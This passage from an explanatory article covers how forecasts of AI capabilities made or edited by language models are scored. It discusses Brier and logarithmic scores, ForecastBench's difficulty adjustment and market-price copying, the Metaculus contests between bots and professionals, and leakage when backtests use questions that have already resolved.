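# Evaluating AI capability forecasts written or revised by language models

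## What makes a forecast scoreable, and the ways a language model can take part

A capability forecast is a dated statement about what AI systems will be able to do, ideally with a probability, such as "There is an 80% chance that some AI system will pass this test by the end of June." Governments, companies and researchers use these forecasts to judge how soon they need to prepare for a capability. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of them. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do the research for some forecasts, polish the wording of others and write a growing number themselves. Evaluating these forecasts means finding out whether they come true as often as their probabilities imply, whether the models have any skill at forecasting AI capabilities in particular, and who is responsible when a forecast turns out badly.

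AI forecasters' predictions are already scored against outcomes. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, an earlier survey ranked 413 forecasters on their predictions for 2025. They registered their numbers in advance, and the organisers resolved the questions after the year ended. The group's combined forecast, the median of the individual medians, was about right on AI test scores, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A language model could answer the same survey questions.

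### The parts of a scoreable forecast

To be scoreable, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a resolution rule and a probability. Newcomers tend to leave out the resolution rule. It sets out in advance which source and which AI systems count when deciding whether the event happened, and what to do if the source disappears.

One example of a complete capability forecast concerns OSWorld, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for AI systems that operate a computer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes OSWorld as 361 tasks that a model must carry out on a virtual machine running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a corrected version in July 2025, and the best score on that version was 79.6% in April 2026. The forecast is that there is an 80% chance that the best OSWorld-Verified score published by developers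 will reach 83% by 30 June 2026.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, tells a story of how AI might develop over the following years, and most of it can't be scored. The review *Checking in on AI-2027* complains that the scenario arguably undersold how far AI would already have entered software work, but the reviewer couldn't mark it down for that because it made no specific claim on the point. A footnote does predict that AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for OpenAI's Operator and 70% for a typical skilled person. Readers can measure how far off that was, but without a probability they can't tell whether the prediction was overconfident. It also isn't obvious which scores to compare it with, since OSWorld-Verified replaced the original benchmark three months later. A scenario is still useful because it can explain how one development would bring about the next, which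 a list of probabilities doesn't do, but it can't earn a track record the way such a list can.

Many forecasts have some of what scoring requires but not all of it. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a set of forecasting tests that includes a "time capsule" of questions about events that had not yet happened. One question is whether, by December 2028, any model that is not a transformer (the design behind today's language models) will top the leaderboard of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. That question has an event, a deadline and a source, and needs only a probability. Another is about the first drug "designed primarily by artificial intelligence" to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. It has no deadline, and somebody will have to decide what "primarily"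 means.

A number in a forecast can be a predicted quantity rather than a probability. Wu and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the best score that any system without tools would have in October 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. It answered 63%, up from 56.8% in April. The 63% is a predicted test score, with no indication of how confident the model was in it.

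Resolution rules get long because short ones don't cover every situation that arises. On Manifold, a site where people bet on questions like these, the rule for *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* specifies a single source, assigns a score exactly on a boundary to the higher band, and allows any AI system that works within realistic deployment constraints. Even so, a commenter worried that people might no longer run the old version of the benchmark. A later Manifold market, *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?*, is voided if anyone substantially modifies or discontinues the benchmark.

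### Generated, assisted and edited forecasts

A language model can contribute to a forecast at several stages, so it is useful to classify forecasts by how the probability or date was chosen. In a model-generated forecast, the model chose it. In a model-assisted forecast, a person chose it after using a model for research or advice. In a model-edited forecast, a person chose it and a model revised only the wording.

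Suppose an analyst is working on the OSWorld-Verified question. If she publishes the 0.8 that a forecasting system gave her, the forecast is model-generated, even if it carries her name. If she had 0.6 in mind, read the system's reasons and moved to 0.75, it is model-assisted. If she reached 0.75 on her own and then had a chatbot edit the paragraph, it is model-edited. These categories are not strict. An analyst who reads the system's advice and copies its number every time is publishing model-generated forecasts under another label. And an editing model that changes "by 30 June" to "by the summer", or "75%" to "likely", removes information needed to score the forecast, even though her judgement hasn't changed.

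Models also write and resolve questions, which are separate roles from forecasting. For CUSP, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o turn the abstracts of scientific papers into questions and had Grok-3, a model from a different company, check them. *Hurtling through 2026*, which reviews old predictions about AI, reports that the models Sol and Fable agree that one prediction is "pretty clearly not met yet". A human forecast is still a human forecast when a model judges it, but the model's reading becomes part of the resolution rule. If the same model both forecasts and judges, a good score could reflect only its agreement with itself.

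### How a forecasting system arrives at a probability

One can simply ask a chatbot for a probability, but early results with this method were poor. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a paper on a newer benchmark, reports that in 2023 Schoenegger and Park found GPT-4 was not significantly better than always answering 50%. A year later, Halawi and colleagues came near the accuracy of human crowds by adding news search and structured reasoning. Current systems therefore surround the model with a scaffold of prompts, search tools and software that takes it through a research process.

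The system from the company Cassi AI is typical. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it first breaks the question into sub-questions and search queries, then retrieves current material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and a further model analyses their reasoning and produces the final number. For the OSWorld-Verified question, the sub-questions might include how fast the best score has risen over the past year, which companies are likely to release a model before July, and how many of the remaining tasks are faulty. The search step is important for a subject like AI because the current leaderboard is usually newer than the model's knowledge cutoff.

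Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes one run of a system from the company FutureSearch. The blog's author asked how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (copies of the model, each with a piece of the research) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, and $8 in credits, it returned a probability of 7% with 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave 5 to 10%, depending on how an ambiguity in the wording was read. Because the event was loosely defined, the human's answer varied by 5 percentage points, while the two systems differed by only 1.8. FutureSearch's explanation included a warning that the United States has no routine population-wide count of colds, so even a real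 halving might be hard to demonstrate in 2040. There may therefore be no way to resolve the forecast, even though it has an event, a deadline and a probability.

### Scoring a probability

Once a question has resolved, scoring it takes one line of arithmetic. The most common formula is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − x)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is the score of someone who claims to know nothing. Brier published the idea in a weather journal in 1950, and papers on tests for language models, such as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), still cite his paper.

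The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is −ln(p) if the event happened and −ln(1 − p) if it did not. Again, lower is better. The two differ most when a forecaster is certain and wrong. A forecaster who gives 0 to something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1, which is the worst possible but finite. The logarithmic score for the same forecast is infinite, so the forecaster's average stays infinite however accurate the later forecasts are.

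Both are proper scoring rules: forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a probability of 0.7. If she reports 0.7, then seven times in ten she scores 0.3² = 0.09, and three times in ten 0.7² = 0.49. The average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she rounds her belief up to certainty and reports 1, she scores 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, for an average of 0.30. Exaggerating costs her 0.09. The general case is just as short. For a belief q and a report p, the expected Brier score is

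q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and the forecaster cannot control it. The second term is a penalty for reporting anything other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. For the logarithmic score, setting the derivative of the expected score to zero also gives p = q. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected logarithmic score of about 0.61, where lower is better. A report of 0.9 has an expected score of about 0.76, and a report of 1 has an infinite one.

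Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the score is the plain gap between p and x, without squaring, a forecaster who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she reports honestly and 0.30 if she reports 1, so she does better by exaggerating. Counting right answers has a milder version of the problem, since a "yes" scores the same at 51% confidence as at 99%. This matters for language models because the people who build forecasting systems train them, and choose between versions, by their scores. If they use the plain gap, they will select for systems that answer 0 or 1.

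The Brier score also gives developers a reason to average several runs. Suppose five runs of a system give 0.55, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 for an event that then happens. Their Brier scores average 0.084, while the average forecast, 0.73, scores 0.073, which is better because lower scores are better. The Brier score of the mean forecast always equals the mean of the individual Brier scores minus the variance of the forecasts. The best single run can still beat the average, but nobody knows beforehand which run that will be.

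### One question, settled under different rules

The OSWorld-Verified score passed 83% before the end of June, so x = 1. Wu and colleagues record that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4% in May 2026, the month in which the company released it, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8*. A forecast of 0.8 gets a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a logarithmic score of 0.22. A forecast of 0.3 gets a Brier score of (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and a logarithmic score of 1.20. If the score had reached only 82%, x would have been 0 and the Brier scores would have been 0.64 and 0.09.

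That result depends on the words "going by the scores that developers publish". The OSWorld-Verified team also keeps an official leaderboard, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces as of 7 August. Claude Opus 4.8 is not among the entries above 80%. The first entry to pass 83%, dated 21 May, is an agent framework (a model plus extra software). No model running without such additions passes 83% until 1 August.

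| Rule for settling the question | First result of 83% or more | Answer on 30 June | Brier score of 0.8 | Brier score of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' published scores | Claude Opus 4.8, 83.4%, May | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Official leaderboard, any system | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7, 83.6%, 21 May | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Official leaderboard, models without added software | Claude Fable 5, 86.0%, and Claude Opus 5, 83.4%, both 1 August | No | 0.64 | 0.09 |

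The two forecasters' ranking reverses under the last rule, even though their forecasts and the AI systems are unchanged. A forecaster has to predict both how the technology will progress and what result the rule will give, and a score means little to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

The starting figure was also uncertain. The leaderboard site Steel traces the 79.6% to Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, and notes that Anthropic later replaced the number after revising its testing software. The official leaderboard lists a model called Holo3 at 80.4% on 20 April. On 26 June, four days before the deadline, the benchmark's makers announced OSWorld 2.0 on the official *OSWorld* page. If the question had included a clause like Manifold's, which voids a question when the benchmark changes substantially, a forecaster on the losing side could have tried to invoke that clause. AI benchmarks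 often get corrections and successors, so capability forecasts have this problem more often than election forecasts do.

### Scoring dates and quantities

Many capability forecasts name a date or an amount instead of a yes-or-no probability. The original CUSP question about OSWorld-Verified, for example, was in which month the score would reach 83%. Every model in the study named a month later than May. Wu and colleagues grade a date by the formula exp(−0.1 × d), where d is the error in months. An exact hit gets 1, a forecast four months off gets 0.67, and one a year off gets 0.30. This grade is easy to compute, but a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone who is nearly sure of September can get the same grade as someone who picks it as the middle of a five-year range.

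A better way is to break the date up into a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose that in April a forecaster had given 0.1 for reaching 83% by the end of that month, then 0.3 by the end of May, 0.5 by June, 0.7 by July and 0.8 by August. A system reached that score in May, so the outcomes are one no and four yeses. The Brier scores are 0.01, 0.49, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, for an average of about 0.18. As the steps shrink until they are continuous, the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score, a standard proper score for a whole distribution over dates or amounts. The series also works for events that may never happen, since the forecaster can stop short of 1. The Manifold market on when OSWorld-Verified would be saturated (defined as a score of 95%) lacks that option. Its four choices are the quarters of 2026, and at one point they stood at 20%, 29%, 31% and 20%, which adds up to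 100% and leaves no probability that no system gets there that year. On 7 August the top score on the official leaderboard was 90.2%.

For forecasts of quantities, the simplest measure is the average absolute error. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) used it on a task close to capability forecasting, in which a model predicts a benchmark score from a description of the benchmark and the test set-up. GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.6 points on a 100-point scale. When it reported high confidence, the average error fell to 9.9 points, so its confidence was somewhat informative about its accuracy.

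Forecasters can express that confidence directly by giving quantiles. At one stage, the crowd forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 72.3% and quartiles of 62.9% and 82.3%. The crowd thus saw a one-in-four chance of a result below 62.9% and the same chance of one above 82.3%. The usual score for quantiles penalizes each point of distance between the quantile and the result. For the lower quartile, the penalty is 0.75 per point if the result falls below it and 0.25 per point if the result falls above it. These weights are swapped for the upper quartile, and both are 0.5 for the median.

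Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the result of that question, the best OSWorld score of 2025, as 66.3%, and a later edit raised it to 72.6%. The Metaculus forecast's total penalty is 7.8 against the first figure and 5.0 against the second, which is a third of a percentage point from the forecast's median. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench, its standing test of AI forecasters, in the fall of 2026.

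### Calibration, and what one score can show

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which she gives 80% happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration is a property of a batch of forecasts, so a single forecast, such as the 0.8 on OSWorld-Verified, can't be calibrated or miscalibrated.

Calibration is only part of being a good forecaster. Suppose five of ten questions resolve yes. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to all of them is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster gives 0.8 to five questions, four of which resolve yes, and 0.2 to the other five, one of which resolves yes. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her score is 0.16, which is better because she distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. If she had rounded her forecasts to 1 and 0, she would have scored 0.20 and no longer been calibrated. The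 Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, so people often report calibration separately.

A model that is well calibrated on one kind of question may be poorly calibrated on another. Wu and colleagues measured the average gap between several models' confidence and how often they were right. For GPT-5.4, the gap was 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about which technical approach would lead to a scientific advance. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, every model they tested was overconfident, with gaps between 0.16 and 0.31. Those questions cover all of science, and about a quarter of the events are in AI.

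A forecast of 0.8 on the OSWorld-Verified question scores 0.04 whether it came from an analyst, GPT-5.4 or a random number generator, so one can score model-generated forecasts exactly like human ones. Interpreting the scores is harder. If the true chance of reaching 83% by June was only 0.3, a forecaster who gave 0.8 misjudged it badly but still had a three in ten chance of scoring 0.04. Scoring more questions helps if the questions are independent. One strong new model can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks in the same week, in which case a dozen questions about those benchmarks may provide little more evidence than one. Even over hundreds of independent questions, a low average score could come from easy questions or from a model that had already seen the answers.

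## Skill compared with what: markets, crowds and expert forecasters

A forecaster has skill if her forecasts are more accurate than a baseline, a simple forecast anyone could have used instead. The weakest baseline is to answer 50% every time, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A slightly better one uses only the overall rate of yes answers. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 33% of the yes-or-no questions in a 2026 tournament for forecasting bots resolved yes. Answering 33% to every question would have scored about 0.22. Market prices and expert panels are much harder to beat.

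Raw scores are comparable only if everyone answered the same questions. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. On the 57 questions that were taken from prediction markets and have since resolved, the group's median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.083. The market scored 0.100 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' score was 17% better. They would look slightly worse than the market if compared with its average of 0.077 over all the benchmark's resolved market questions, because their 57 questions were harder. These figures come from *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data by a pseudonymous author.

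### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) issues a new set of questions every two weeks. Half of the standard questions are now market questions, taken from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%, which software generates from regularly updated statistics. Forecasters give one probability for each market question and up to eight for each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. In the first round, superforecasters beat the best language model by a wide margin (p < 0.001), and the leading models did only about as well as the median forecast from a survey of the public.

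The models kept changing after that and the human forecasts did not. By early 2026 the superforecasters and the newest models had no questions in common, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, acknowledge. The institute therefore adjusts each score for the difficulty of the question:

adjusted score = Brier score of the forecast − difficulty of the question

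In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the difficulty of a market question is the market's own Brier score, which is subtracted from the forecaster's raw score to give an adjusted score. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to an event that then happens, her raw score is 0.04. If the market was at 0.6, its score was 0.16, and her adjusted score is −0.12, which is very good. If the market was at 0.95, her adjusted score is about +0.04, because she was less accurate than the market.

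Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty with a regression that treats every score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. If models A and B answered one set of questions, and B and C another, B's results make it possible to compare A with C. This assumes that B was equally good both times, but a model's knowledge goes out of date. Dominus notes that the institute drops models from the estimation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

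Since March 2026 the leaderboard has reported results as a Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √B)

B is the adjusted score plus the average difficulty of the whole pool of questions. A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is −0.0173, and the average difficulty in August was 0.0769, so their B is 0.0596 and their index is 75.6.

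A reader pointed out that this index is not a proper score, because for a single question it reduces to the absolute difference between probability and outcome, which rewards stating probabilities more extreme than the forecaster believes. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded this but said the ranking is unaffected, which is correct because taking the square root of two averages doesn't change which is larger.

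Index values from different dates aren't comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they made no new forecasts and their adjusted score stayed the same. The average difficulty of the pool had risen by more than a third, which lowered everyone's index.

The choice of scale also affects forecasts of when models will match superforecasters on the benchmark. Early in 2026, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in Brier scores and expected this to happen in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. A later extrapolation gave March 2027. Switching to the Brier Index moved that date to May 2027, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. Models matched superforecasters before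 the central date of any of these capability forecasts.

New systems wait 50 days before they join the main leaderboard, so that enough of their questions can resolve. Rankings on market questions can still change after that; Dominus reports from the institute's analysis that about 70% of the systems in the top quarter stay there. A preliminary leaderboard gives results after about ten days, but it covers only dataset questions. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objected to people citing the preliminary leaderboard as evidence of parity, because superforecasters still led the main one.

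### The parity finding of July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters on the main leaderboard. It tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecaster median. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the system from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if the system and the superforecaster median were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time.

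None of these values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05, but failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. With few enough questions, any two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable, and the human side of the comparison has only 57 resolved market questions, which count for as much in the overall score as 521 dataset forecasts. The institute warned that the results could shift as more questions resolve, and that they fit parity better than AI superiority.

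On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement because many concern one-off events and can't be answered by looking up a time series.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human competitors "left the track two years ago". The company sells superforecasters' services, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the facts it relies on aren't in dispute. The superforecasters made all their predictions in July 2024. They worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news comes in. Good Judgment also complains that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions from another source.

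The age of the forecasts matters because the institute takes the margin by which superforecasters beat the markets of 2024 and assumes that they would do as well against the markets of 2026. They might do better, since people can now use AI tools too. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which help from GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. Superforecasters might instead do worse if market prices have become more accurate.

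The comparison is also unfair to the models. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that it compares single models with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than most of the crowd's members. This objection applies less to Cassi, whose system combines several models.

Dominus also checked the difficulty adjustment, and correcting for the superforecasters' particular mix of questions only moved their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The mix could have mattered because forecasters gain ground on the market where the market is least certain, so a set with many uncertain questions could make whoever answered it look more skilled. The larger problem is that nobody has measured how good superforecasters are now. The institute planned a new round with them for the fall of 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

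### What a copied price is worth

Entrants on the main leaderboard see the market's price with each market question. Dominus found that this price dates from the day the question set was built, ten days before forecasts are due, although the Forecasting Research Institute describes it as the current market forecast. The superforecasters saw prices too. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copies the supplied price without reading the question gets a good score.

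| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that entrants saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models scored 51.5, barely better than answering 50% to every question. Seeing the price raised them to a respectable score, but they would have done better still by repeating it unchanged. These models run without news search, so the 51.5 understates what a full forecasting system could do without a price.

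Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a system relies on the market. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Copying would produce a correlation like this, but two good forecasters working separately would also agree often. An earlier version of Cassi's system used the price explicitly, comparing its own forecast with the market's and having a model review any large disagreement. Bastani and colleagues report that this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint from June 2026, found that a statistic meant to isolate what a forecast adds to the price was too noisy to rank systems. Rankings estimated separately on random halves of the questions had a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for Brier scores.

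A system that uses market prices is fine for someone who just wants the best available probability. But many questions about AI capabilities have no active market, and a system that gets most of its accuracy from market prices would be less accurate on them.

### How many entrants beat the market

Dominus also tested whether any of 527 ForecastBench entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, beat the market price. For each entry, Dominus drew 2,000 random resamples of its questions to estimate how much its average adjusted score could vary by luck. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

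Two entries came close to passing: Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017). Either would pass if it were the only entry tested, but among 527 entries, a few will have low p-values by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this by sorting the p-values and applying the strictest threshold to the smallest. If only one of the 527 entries passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0001.

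The result depends on whether the procedure is applied to winners and losers separately or together. Dominus evidently applied it separately, since it found slightly more losers than the uncorrected two-sided test did (442 against 437). If it had tested them together, the hundreds of clear losers would have relaxed the threshold to about 0.04, and both Cassi's system and the superforecasters would have passed. Separate tests are the better choice here because the procedure allows about 5% of all its findings to be false. In a combined test, about 22 of some 440 findings could be false, and the two winners could easily be among them.

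Dominus argues that the two p-values can fairly be interpreted without correction because other people had singled out these two forecasters beforehand. The argument holds for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's point of comparison since 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it led the same leaderboard.

Dominus is a pseudonym, but the description of the method is consistent with the institute's own documents, according to which entrants receive a market forecast and the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of a market question. Dominus also quotes the p-values from the July announcement correctly, and the formula reproduces the published scores of 75.6 and 76.6. Dominus writes that the benchmark fills in missing forecasts with 50%, whereas in the original paper Karger and colleagues used the crowd forecast for market questions.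 This difference doesn't affect the counts, because the reanalysis excludes filled-in forecasts. The counts are Dominus's own calculation, with public code and data, and the institute hasn't endorsed them.

The headline claim, that 442 entries did worse than the price they were given, is somewhat too strong. The test used the price on the due date, which is ten days later than the one entrants saw and more accurate (an average Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084). An entry could therefore beat the price it was given and still be counted as worse. On the published leaderboard, 239 of 273 entries are at or below the index for copying the due-date price, and 204 are at or below the index for copying the older one. About three quarters of the entries therefore did no better than copying the price they were given, which is still a poor result. This is compatible with the July finding, because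 a system can match the superforecasters without clearly beating the market.

### Professionals against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a comparison, now called FutureEval, in which people and bots answer the same questions at about the same time, so the scores need no adjustment for difficulty and the human baseline stays current. In the Spring 2026 season, ten professionals whom Metaculus chose for their records on the site answered 99 questions. They had three days for each, and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, which addresses one of Good Judgment's complaints. Bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, but a bot with web search could still look up a market's price on a similar question.

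The main result compares two teams, using the median forecast of each on yes-or-no questions. To choose the bot team, Metaculus takes the ten bots that scored best on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot selected. If an event happens, the bot team's score on that question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the bot and the professionals were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals give 70% to something that happens, a score of −20 corresponds to a bot forecast of about 57%, and −1.25 to about 69%.

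| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | about 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 0.935 |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals in the first four seasons, then nearly caught up by the fifth. Better scaffolds seem to be part of the reason. Metaculus enters simple bots that give a model a news summary and a fixed prompt. One of these came second among all bots in the second quarter of 2025, but in Spring 2026 the best of them came 18th out of 173.

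The latest result is in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The table's interval for Summer is calculated from this gap and its p-value, and it is wider than the interval for Spring. Although the measured gap shrank, the Summer data are compatible with a true lead of six points for either side. Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

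Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had won every season "by a large margin", which was true of the four seasons with results published by then. The Spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, was not published until 2 September.

Only the best bots match the professionals. In Summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as far behind the professionals as the top ten bots had been in 2024. Individual professionals also did better than the team comparison suggests. They took six of the top ten places, including the first four, on a combined leaderboard of people and bots. In Spring they had taken nine of the top ten.

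### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting tournament for people. Bots can enter but aren't eligible for prizes. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won it for the first time. The Hindustan Times reports that other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the systems of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the previous cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third.

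A cup ranks entrants by total points. The Summer cup gave the most points to those who were closest to the right answer for longest, so it rewarded people who answered many questions early and kept their forecasts current. That probably favours bots, which can easily revisit every question each day. FutureEval doesn't require updating, as Metaculus (2026) notes in announcing its Summer tournament. Anyone can enter a cup, so the people in it aren't necessarily the best forecasters.

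When a tournament has about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, the winner is usually both skilled and lucky. Astral Codex Ten made this point about the Spring cup and said that people and AI systems were statistically tied. The next cup runs until 1 January 2027.

A rank also depends on who else is ranked. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 cup, in the top 3%. Among the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

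### Why the same system gets different ranks

Cassi's systems have taken part in all of these competitions. In the summer of 2026, one led ForecastBench. Another had come sixth in the Spring bot tournament, and 14th when Metaculus ranked bots and professionals together. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) lists Cassi's bot as fourth in the Summer cup on 20 August. The companies update their systems between events, which could explain some of the differences in rank, but the rules could produce such differences even if the systems stayed the same.

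One reason is how each competition treats missing answers. In the combined Spring ranking, Preseen-Chestnut, a Preseen bot, came 15th by total points because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. It would have come fifth by average score per question, ahead of six of the ten professionals. Metaculus ranks by totals because a high average over few questions is more likely to be luck.

The result also depends on the kind of question. In Spring the bot team lost to the professionals on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple-choice questions (−5.02) but beat them on numerical ones (+3.47). The samples are small, but a tournament with more numerical questions could have had a different winner. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, and half of them come from statistics that software can look up easily.

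The same forecasts can support different conclusions depending on how they are compared. The professionals were clearly ahead by number of wins, doing better than the bot team on 64% of the Spring questions. A split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time if the teams were equally likely to win each question. By average score the teams were close to level, because the bots' wins tended to be larger. An organisation that needs to be slightly closer on most questions would choose the professionals, but one that mostly wants to avoid large errors would have little reason to prefer either.

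### How far the results reach

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as strong human teams on general questions that resolve within a few months. The Metaculus comparison is the best evidence, because the human forecasts are recent and neither side could have known the answers. Claims of parity based on already resolved questions are weaker. No system has been shown to beat the market reliably. On ForecastBench, about half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room for improvement on the market price.

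Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, says that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on traditional questions. But it lists AI progress among the subjects on which their ability is still unproven. General scores can't show how well they forecast AI progress. Metaculus's Spring tournament covered 17 categories, of which AI was one, and the 99 questions that professionals also answered would come to about six per category if spread evenly. Some of the AI-related examples that Metaculus gives aren't about capabilities, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by March 2026 and whether the US government would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

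## Testing foresight when the answers are already known

Metaculus needed a season to collect its 99 shared questions. A tester who wants hundreds of results sooner can use questions that have already resolved. In such a backtest, the tester picks a past date, tells the model to forecast as if it were that day, and scores the answers immediately. Testing a model on several years of questions can take only hours, so developers can learn the same day whether a change to a scaffold helped.

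In a backtest, a model forecasts events that have already happened, and its answer looks the same whether it predicted the outcome, remembered it or looked it up. A person's old forecast, by contrast, has a date that shows it was made before the event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several forms of leakage, the ways later information gets into a backtest.

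### Outcomes in the training data

Using only questions that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff is an obvious precaution, but it may not be enough, because developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November meeting.

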